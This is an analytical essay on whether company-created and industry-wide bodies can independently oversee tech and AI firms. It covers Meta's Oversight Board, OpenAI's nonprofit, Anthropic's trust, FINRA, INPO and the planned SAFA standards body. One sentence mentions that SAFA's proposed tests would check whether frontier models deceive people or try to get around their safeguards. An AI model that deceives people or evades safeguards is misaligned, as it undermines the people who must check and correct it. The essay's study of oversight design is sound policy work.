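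Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, in which trustees hold the money for a set purpose and Meta can't take it back. The trust owns a separate company that employs the staff, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), the trustees approve the budget and formally appoint and remove members.

Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, then chose the other members jointly with them. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook promised that the board would take the lead in later appointments, and the board's charter (2023) has a board committee select new members. Both Meta and the public can propose candidates. Because the board chooses its own successors, it may continue to resemble the people Meta first picked, though this influence should fade as their three-year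 terms end.

The board does even better on removal. Trustees may dismiss a member for violating the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Meta says it can't fire members, and it bars current and former employees, and spouses of current employees, from joining.

A user whose post Meta has removed must first go through the company's own appeals, and then has 15 days to ask the board for a review, according to an explainer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The board picks the few cases it will hear, and Meta can refer others. Members ask whether Meta followed its own rules and whether the result fits international human rights law. Kenji Yoshino, the board member and constitutional lawyer, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he sees this as something like judicial review, with Meta's community standards in place of statutes.

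The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post or take it down. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated deepfake video because it contained hate speech against refugees. The board can also ask Meta to apply a ruling to identical posts, which Meta has promised to do where technically and operationally feasible.

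The Oversight Board's scope is much narrower than its reputation as Meta's "supreme court" suggests. It cannot review a post that is unlawful in a country connected with the post, and according to the Lawfare explainer, Meta decides whether this exclusion applies. For its first five years, the board could review individual posts but not penalties on a user's whole account, even though losing an account can do far more damage. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reported plans for a pilot that would cover such penalties. The board needs Meta's consent for larger changes because Meta must approve amendments to its governing documents.

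Members also depend on Meta for information. The company briefs them on non-public details of its moderation systems, which is more than most outsiders get. But in October 2021 the board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave high-profile users an extra layer of review. The *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the programme's workings the month before. The board later examined cross-check in detail and made more than 32 recommendations. Aswad and colleagues rightly count this among its achievements, but the board learned how much it had been missing only after the newspaper reported on leaked documents.

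### What the board has changed

The board has now made more than 200 rulings on individual posts, and Meta has honoured them. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* notes that these are a tiny fraction of the millions of requests the board has received, and that a decision can take months. Even if there were only two million requests, the board would have decided about one in 10,000. Meta has paid it more than $280 million, or about $1.4 million per decision. That figure overstates the cost of a decision, because the money also covers other work and future years, but this model would still be too expensive for a complaints service for ordinary users.

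The board has more influence through its recommendations on Meta's rules, and the resulting changes help people who have never heard of it. According to the co-chairs, the recommendations led Meta to start telling users which rule they broke when it removes a post. Since early 2025, Meta has also offered some people who commit a first minor violation an educational exercise instead of a penalty on their account. When an automated system kept removing breast cancer posts because they contained nudity, the board pushed Meta to develop better ways of recognising posts meant to raise awareness.

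Meta's oversight board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but it can only make recommendations about the rules that affect billions of people. Meta must respond publicly to those recommendations but does not have to follow them.

Yoshino and Lemos cite the Oversight Board's own count, in which Meta has adopted roughly 75% of more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. Meta counted 326 recommendations that it had answered by December 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), has listed a lower figure, 60% of over 250 recommendations implemented or in progress, which is probably just an older count.

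"In part" can mean very different amounts of change, and the 75% gives a recommendation to reword a notice the same weight as one to stop favouring famous users. Meta might also have made some of the changes anyway, so the figure isn't a success rate. It does show that the company takes the advice seriously enough to act on much of it, and few outside advisers to a large company have a comparable record.

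### The rule changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States and stop looking proactively for many kinds of violation. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that Meta also rolled back hate speech rules protecting immigrants and LGBTQ users. Meta did not consult the Oversight Board on these changes, which were among the largest to its content policy since the board began work.

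The board later criticised the changes as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*). It also complained that Meta had not said publicly whether it had checked the effects on human rights beforehand.

Meta had not broken any promise, though. It has sometimes asked the board for advice on a major policy, but only when it chose to. Yoshino compares the community standards to statutes and the board to a court, which makes Meta both the legislature and the defendant. If Meta loosens a rule, a post that the board would have ordered it to remove last year may be acceptable this year. The AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness. International human rights law gives the board a second standard that Meta can't rewrite, but the board can still only make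 recommendations about policy changes.

A coalition of more than 250 advocates, researchers and fact-checkers called on the members of Meta's Oversight Board to resign together. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, the coalition's letter accused Meta of having "abandoned any pretense of oversight". In July 2020, before the board had decided any cases, Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter* (2020) had already asked its American members to resign unless Meta gave them power to act on voter suppression and climate denial.

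The argument for resigning is that the members' reputations make Meta look more accountable than it is. But if they resigned, users whose posts Meta wrongly removes would lose their only outside appeal, and Meta would be rid of a critic it was paying for. The members stayed, and the board began working on the new hate speech policy. Their choice is defensible, but a threat to resign carries less weight if people see that members will stay even when Meta bypasses the board on this scale.

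Meta's Oversight Board can comment on policy decisions such as feature rollouts, before or after Meta makes them, but it can't stop them. In March 2026 the board warned of human rights risks in a worldwide rollout of Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to each other's posts. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded with a public statement in September, when Meta announced tests of the system in parts of Latin America.

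### Who pays after 2028

In 2024 Meta pledged the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). At the start of April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. The news came during a year in which Meta had been dismantling much of its moderation system and handing the work to AI and to users, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026).

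Engadget then reported that Meta had paid only half of a smaller instalment meant for 2028, while the two sides discussed the board's future. A Meta spokesperson said the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed".

The two sides reached a settlement of sorts on 28 May. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced a payment into the trust that would secure the board's operations through 2028, but he did not give the amount. *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) attributes the $13 million figure to Platformer and notes that Meta may still stop funding the board afterwards. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives the same figure but credits Reuters, whose report said the board had not disclosed it. If $13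 million is right, the payment is less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 pledge. Meta has made no public promise for 2029 or later.

The trust prevents Meta from reclaiming the money after a ruling it dislikes, but it protects the board only until the money runs out. As that date approaches, Meta is deciding whether the board that judges it will still exist in three years. There is no public evidence that this has softened a ruling, and the board kept criticising Meta through the summer and autumn. Even so, members and staff very likely think about Meta's power over the board's future.

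An endowment would remove the problem. At a 4% return, a $750 million fund would pay $30 million a year indefinitely. Meta could easily afford a fund of that size, which is less than three times what it has already paid the board.

New customers would also help. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) wrote that the board was expanding its work to the wider technology industry, particularly AI. Engadget learned that some AI companies had privately signalled interest, and that the board had asked Meta in autumn 2025 to approve the necessary changes to its governing documents. Meta had not agreed by April. It had readily allowed the trust to fund a body that settles content disputes in Europe, but AI companies are its direct competitors. Board members have spent years hearing confidential details of how Meta works, and Meta might not want them advising a rival.

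The request shows how meeting one test can make another harder to meet. The briefings that keep members well informed also give Meta a reason to restrict whom they may work for, which keeps the board dependent on a single funder. The board can still publish on AI without anyone's permission, as it did in July with a test of leading chatbots. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, treated that test as a bid for influence beyond Meta. But the board can't make binding decisions for an AI company unless Meta lets it.

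### Google's council and Axon's board

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member withdrew. Google closed the council after little more than a week, before it had held a meeting. Because Google had chosen every member and could close the council without anyone's agreement, the council would hardly have been independent even with good access to information and adequate funding.

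Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had better results at first. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools, without the board's usual review. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

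That episode counts both for and against advisory boards. The board had no power to stop the plan, and Axon bypassed it on the most serious question the board ever faced. Yet the public quarrel made it harder for Axon to go ahead. Board members can create that pressure by resigning, even without formal authority, if they are well known and have other jobs. But they can resign only once, and the company then has fewer internal critics.

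### OpenAI's nonprofit

At OpenAI, by contrast, the overseer created the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, with a cap on investors' profits and the nonprofit in control, according to The Decoder's *AI pioneers warn OpenAI's corporate overhaul could betray its original mission*. On paper this was about as strong as oversight gets, because the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive and owed their duty to a mission rather than to shareholders.

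In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and within five days Altman was back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. No rule had changed, and the board's decision was legally valid. But the board could not run the company when its staff and main investor could go elsewhere, so it had much less power than its formal control suggested. The directors also gave very little explanation for the dismissal, which made it harder for anyone to support them.

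OpenAI then planned to end the nonprofit's control. In an open letter reported by Fortune, critics including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and former employees argued that the plan would betray the nonprofit's charitable purpose. They said it would also strip the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, of their power to protect the public as the nonprofit's beneficiary.

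OpenAI backed down and left its nonprofit in control. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new for-profit corporation and can remove them. The foundation held about 26% of the shares at the time. The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring on conditions, including that the corporation's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. These conditions are stronger than a company policy because OpenAI agreed to them with public officials who can go to court to enforce them.

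The weak point is that almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the corporation's board at the time of the restructuring, so the overseers were largely overseeing themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* described that committee in 2024 as almost independent, with the power to stop a model's release over safety concerns. An essay in Just Security objects that the committee's decisions are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has ever used this power against management's wishes or whether the question has never come up.

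The committee also depends on staff to tell it what is going wrong. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote an open letter to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that the way the company handled their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They deny being the source of a leak to the press, and this is only their side of the dispute. But if they are even partly right about the effect on colleagues, the committee's power to stop a release is less useful, because frightened engineers are less likely to report the problems that would justify using it.

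### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences the company by choosing directors rather than by ruling on cases, and by July 2026 its appointees made up a majority of the board. Yoshino and Lemos call this "genuinely innovative". Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance its mission against profit.

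Yoshino and Lemos list three weaknesses in the trust. The agreement that governs it was not public when they wrote, its trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it. The short terms would be more of a danger if management, rather than fellow trustees, decided on renewal. The shareholders' power is the serious problem, because outsiders can't judge how secure the trust is without knowing how many shareholders could overrule it and on what. Yoshino and Lemos wrote before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and a listed company has to disclose much more about who controls it.

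Anthropic's board can amend the safety policy that gives the trust its veto, so it could weaken or remove that veto. A board with a majority of trust-appointed directors might be reluctant to do so over the trustees' objections, but no public conflict between the trust and the company has yet tested this. OpenAI's nonprofit board also looked strong until it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and he was reinstated within days.

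The table shows how the five bodies measure up on the seven tests. "Yes" means the body is free of the company's control in that respect, and a dash means the answer is unclear from its history.

| Test | Meta's Oversight Board | Google's council | Axon's board | OpenAI's nonprofit | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Mostly, after the first round | No | Not at first | Partly: boards overlap | Yes, after the first trustees |
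| Removal | Yes | No | – | On paper, but not in 2023 | Partly: one-year terms |
| Money | Partly: nothing promised after 2028 | – | – | Partly: much of its wealth is company shares | – |
| Scope | No: Meta must agree to changes | No | – | Yes | Partly |
| Information | Partly | – | – | Partly: relies on staff | – |
| Company must obey | On posts, but not on policy | No | No | Yes | On choosing directors and little else |
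| Safe from closure or bypass | No: bypassed in 2025 | No: closed in 2019 | No: bypassed in 2022 | Partly: attorneys general set conditions | Partly: shareholders can override |

None of the five gets a clear "yes" on the last test.

### Can a company create an independent board?

Some critics think this result is inevitable. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A company that sets up an oversight board voluntarily decides what powers and money the board gets.
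2. Whatever a company grants voluntarily, it can later withdraw, narrow or decline to renew.
3. It will do so once the board's decisions cost it enough.
4. A board that the company can disable when the stakes are highest is not independent.

It follows that no company-created board can be independent. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, comes close to this position, describing the board as a body that exists "at the whim of its creator" and whose case decisions "technically bind no one". When Meta calls a ruling binding, it means it has promised to comply. No court enforces the ruling as it would a judgment.

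The first premise is mostly true, although OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general. The second is closer to what companies have done, but it is too strong as a claim about what they could do. A company can permanently give up money or power. Meta can't recover what it has paid into the trust. A company could also endow a board permanently, give it voting shares, or sign a contract that affected users can enforce. The companies in the table chose weaker arrangements, with money for a few years or powers that shareholders can override.

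The record on the third premise is mixed. Google, Axon and Meta all bypassed or closed a body when it became inconvenient, but Meta has also obeyed more than 200 rulings, even as enthusiasm for the board fell. Meta probably complies because restoring a post has little downside, while openly defying its own board would bring bad headlines and awkward questions from regulators. A harder test would be a ruling that hurt Meta more than the bad headlines would.

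An order to hold back a leading AI model for three months could cost its developer billions, far more than anything the Oversight Board has asked of Meta. Meta's good record of compliance is therefore evidence that such a board can work for decisions that cost the company little, such as correcting one user's treatment, but it is very little evidence of whether a developer would obey an order to delay a release. The same doubt applies to SAFA, which its three founders hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

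As for the fourth premise, independence comes in degrees. A board may be free to decide small cases but not large ones. The critics' argument therefore does not prove that company-created boards are worthless, but it holds for the decisions that people worried about catastrophe care about most, unless the company has already given up its power to intervene by the time the decision arises.

Members of the Oversight Board reply that a well-designed body can restrain a company and that AI companies should build one soon. Suzanne Nossel has argued that Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's model should behave, has no means of enforcement and doesn't recognise users' rights. Her *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience on Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would need. An Anthropic board member had used the same image of Odysseus to explain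 why the company was dropping its firmest promise. On 1 October the whole Oversight Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

Yoshino and Lemos propose the most specific design for an oversight board. They want funding that the company can't revoke, and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. The board would control its own membership and have a defined remit, with a duty to act. It would publish its decisions with reasons and make clear which are binding and which are advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. It would judge the company against standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos accept that AI governance differs from content moderation but think the problem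 of constraining private power is much the same in both.

These writers have an interest in the answer, because the board may lose its only funder after 2028 and AI companies are the most promising replacements. Engadget observes that members have a vested interest in a wider role, although Nossel denied that she was directly pitching the board to Anthropic. Their proposals may still be right, and people who have spent years inside such a body know where it is weak. Yoshino and Lemos admit that their board is "far from perfect". It would not meet their own standard on funding, because Meta can decline to renew its support.

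Their list covers appointment, removal, money and binding force well, but it barely covers the other tests. It does not give the body a right to see the company's records or question its staff, which the cross-check affair suggests the body would need. It also does not require the company to bring major decisions to the body before acting. A developer could adopt every item on the list and still release a dangerous model without asking the body, much as Meta changed its rules in January 2025 without asking its board.

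## Industry-wide self-regulation: the FINRA model and the planned AI standards authority

A company can close or bypass a board it set up itself. A body shared by a whole industry should be harder to get rid of, since no single member controls it. American stockbrokers have worked under such a body since 1939. Its modern form, FINRA, is the model for SAFA, the planned AI standards authority, but FINRA gets most of its strength from laws that SAFA would not have behind it.

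### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) summarises. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets, oversees it. FINRA's rules cover about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers.

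Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. A member of a voluntary association can resign over a ruling it dislikes and keep trading.

FINRA drafts its own rules but has to file them with the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject or amend them. Its inspectors visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Inspectors can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The app had failed during the market turmoil of March 2020, and the company had given millions of customers false or misleading information.

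A firm can appeal against a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024, in a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm, and so shut it down, before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The court's reason was that the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may use unsupervised, even one with a statute behind it.

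### How customers fare

A customer who thinks a broker cheated or badly advised them can take the firm to FINRA's arbitration forum, and the firm has to take part. Most brokerage contracts prevent the customer from going to court instead. One arbitrator normally decides claims of up to $100,000, usually from written submissions if the claim is for $50,000 or less. Larger claims go to a hearing before three arbitrators. The decision is binding, and FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't pay within 30 days.

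In FINRA's published statistics, most customer cases end in a settlement and arbitrators decide only about a fifth. Over the past decade, the yearly share of decided cases in which customers won some damages has ranged from about a quarter to nearly half. These seemingly low rates don't prove bias, because firms have good reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, which leaves arbitrators with the weaker ones.

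Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru looked for bias more directly in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), a study of roughly 9,000 cases. FINRA gives both sides the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out names it doesn't want. Some arbitrators consistently favour the industry, and these were 40% more likely to be chosen for a case than those who favour customers. Large firms use the forum repeatedly and learn which arbitrators favour them, while most customers use it only once, so the results can tilt towards the firms without any dishonesty at FINRA.

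Customers who win don't always get their money either. The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose members represent investors, calculated that about one in three awards to customers in 2013 went unpaid. The figure is old and comes from an interested party. Awards can go unpaid because the threat of expulsion doesn't work on a firm that has already closed, and FINRA has no fund to cover what the firm owes.

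*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also reports several complaints about FINRA's enforcement. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors, it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG makes its money from securities litigation, and its count covers only one year. Bennett, however, was well placed to know how brokerages weighed fines against the cost of complying.

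Even so, customers of a FINRA member firm can require it to arbitrate their disputes, and no AI company offers as much to the people its systems harm.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, proposes a standards body that would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that exceeded them would count as "frontier-class". Developers would let the body review such a model up to 30 days before release. It would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Taking part would be voluntary until the tests had been shown to work. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market.

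The board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt, but powerful foreign and open models would not. The body would at first consult developers when writing its tests, but would eventually have its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

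Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who rarely agree, praised the idea. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's "FINRA for AI" with Dario Amodei's preference for a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could from its first day block a release.

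The government was working on a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Companies had reason to like the idea, because a standing body with known tests would be more predictable than the government's recent interventions. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's moves excessive.

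The SEC seems an odd supervisor for AI, but Kahn explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Congress wrote that authority for the securities industry, however. A president could ask the SEC to help with AI, but making developers join a private body, obey it and pay its fines would probably take a new law.

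A draft executive order circulated inside the administration. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, and Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, described a public-private body that would supervise releases. The order had stalled by late August. Mark Zuckerberg had raised concerns about a national regulator in a call to President Trump that month. Constantin (2026) writes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that two options remained after that, a FINRA-style body funded by the companies and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin sees a pattern in which proposals for binding review come back as voluntary ones after companies have talked to the White House. The timing fits that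 pattern, but the administration already disliked regulation, so the companies may not have changed anyone's mind.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were by then talking among themselves. The talks began before Amodei's September essay called for joint testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government stepped in further. On 29 September, days after news of SAFA came out, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

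### What SAFA would do

李 lists four planned tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. It would also certify independent auditors, though their independence is a separate problem.

Spelling out companies' promises could be important, because a pledge to protect model weights "adequately", for example, is almost impossible to break. If SAFA defined adequate protection as, say, a particular list of controls that an outsider checks twice a year, a company could fail, and people would know what it had failed at. The industry already has a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, which identifies good practices, supports research and helps its members share information. But SAFA's founders want a body that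 is more closely involved in testing.

The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA will run its own tests or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some models. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for the work ahead. The group also hasn't set the rules for membership. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are unlikely to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

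The people under discussion for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing group METR, is a possible scientific adviser. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). These are prominent people, but three companies are drawing up the list, and some of those on it may not know they are being considered. The founders had not announced a launch by early December.

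| Feature | FINRA | What stands behind it | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every broker must join | Federal law | Undecided, and no law to make anyone join |
| Rules | FINRA drafts, SEC can reject | Federal law | The founders' working group drafts, and no public agency approves |
| Access | Can demand records and testimony | Rules the SEC approved | Undecided |
| Checking | Inspects firms at least every four years | FINRA's own programme, under SEC supervision | Outside tests before release, possibly its own as well |
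| Penalties | Fines, bans, expulsion | Federal law | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Federal law | None reported |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry ones | Bylaws filed with the SEC | Undecided |
| Complaints | A customer can force a firm into arbitration | Rules the SEC approved | None reported |

Industry funding is the part of FINRA that is easiest to copy without a government, and the part critics like least. The founders could copy some of the rest by signing a contract that lets SAFA fine them, gives it a right to their records and makes leaving expensive. A court would generally enforce this like any other contract. The founders could also give people from outside the industry a majority on the board. These arrangements would bind the three companies that say they want standards, but not a company that refused to sign.

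SAFA's reported tasks don't include handling complaints. Even an exact copy of FINRA would leave out many of the people AI systems harm, because FINRA's arbitration is for customers of its members. Angela Lipps, whom police jailed after a face recognition match, was never a customer of the company that made the software, and that company doesn't build the general-purpose models SAFA is meant to cover. To help someone in her position, an industry body would have to cover products like face recognition software and accept claims from people who aren't customers of its members.

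### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest case for industry self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US commercial reactor operator belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives hear about them in front of one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how strongly this peer pressure affected them.

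American reactors became much more reliable in the following decades. In 1980 the average reactor shut down automatically several times a year because of a problem, and by the 2000s this happened less than once a year. INPO was only partly responsible, since the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Both organizations missed the corrosion that ate a deep hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers found in 2002. Still, few people who know the industry think INPO existed only for appearances.

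The main reason, as Rees's title suggests, is that another Three Mile Island might have closed every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in how the worst of them behaved. By law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every American reactor, however well run, have to contribute. The limit is more than $150 million per reactor, which makes a pool of around $15 billion across over 90 reactors. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and has tied premiums to INPO's grades.

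INPO had a regulator behind it as well. For years INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about poor management at the company's Peach Bottom plant, without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors hard, and the top managers left. Pressure from other utilities mattered a great deal, but only after a public agency had closed the plant.

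AI companies have some of the reasons to cooperate that utilities had in 1979. One company's disaster would surely bring new rules for all of them, and the founders of SAFA seem to know it. But no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI. Most utilities in 1979 also had a local monopoly, so one could help another without losing customers. An AI company may gain a rival's customers within a week of the rival's accident, at least if the accident is too small to scare them away from AI altogether. AI companies therefore have much stronger reasons to cooperate on preventing catastrophes than on anything else.

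The leading developers have no mutual insurer that could refuse to cover a careless member, and no American agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. CAISI can test a model but has no general power to stop its release. But the export controls in June took two models offline for a time, so the government can act when it is alarmed enough. Fear of more such interventions may be one of the main reasons the SAFA talks are continuing. That fear could fade quickly under an administration that calls AI warnings hoaxes.

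INPO would also be a poor model for redress. Plant staff speak frankly to its inspectors partly because the findings stay private, and people who live near a plant can't ask INPO for a ruling or look up the plant's grade. This secrecy may be justified if it helps prevent meltdowns, but a system like it would be useless to someone turned down by a lending algorithm.

### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made his "cartel" accusation before the plan for SAFA became public. In the blog post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he says the dispute over guardrails is about "who writes them, who gets to participate". Some people in the industry share this worry about SAFA, especially on behalf of open-source developers.

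Suppose SAFA's tests cost $5 million per model. That would be 0.025% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but 5% for one that sells $100 million. If big customers and government departments began to require SAFA's approval, the smaller company would have to pay or lose them, even though membership was officially voluntary. Hassabis would reply that models below the frontier are exempt. But the exemption protects smaller companies only as long as the threshold stays high, and under the present plan the body that the largest companies are founding would set it.

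Companies have used standards bodies to shut out rivals before. In 1980 the makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, learned that a fire-safety association might approve a plastic version. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by four votes. The steel manufacturers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court decided in 1988 that this didn't protect them from competition law.

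FINRA's predecessor, the association that ran the Nasdaq stock market, had a worse scandal. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that the odd eighths almost never appeared for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied. The gap between the buying and selling price therefore rarely fell below a quarter of a dollar, and investors paid the difference. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, and in 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its members. The association agreed to spend $100 million on policing them better. It had the trading data all along, but outsiders spotted the pattern and a public agency forced the changes.

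SAFA's lack of a public supervisor also creates a legal problem. Courts have held that competition law doesn't apply where it would conflict with the SEC's supervision of the securities markets, which protects much of what FINRA does. A purely private SAFA would have no such protection. An agreement to test models before release would probably survive a legal challenge, since courts weigh the benefits of a safety standard against any harm to competition. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentions is much riskier, because rivals who agree to hold back their products are doing what cartels do, whatever their motives. The companies may therefore be unable to lawfully use SAFA to coordinate a slowdown, which is what people worried about catastrophe most want from it. Federal oversight backed by statute could solve this, and would also give Gomez a body to appeal to.

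### Who pays the tester

Finance also shows the risk of companies paying their own evaluators. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the rating agencies that graded them, and the agencies gave their highest grades to many bonds that later collapsed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators. FINRA tries to avoid the problem by giving public members a majority on its board, but the paper warns that this safeguard can erode over time as public members acquire interests of their own.

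Their remedy is to split the work. People who receive no industry money would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Each company would promise several years of funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This design is better than anything reported about SAFA. Its weak point is the non-industry money, since the proposal doesn't specify who would provide it and the government currently shows little interest.

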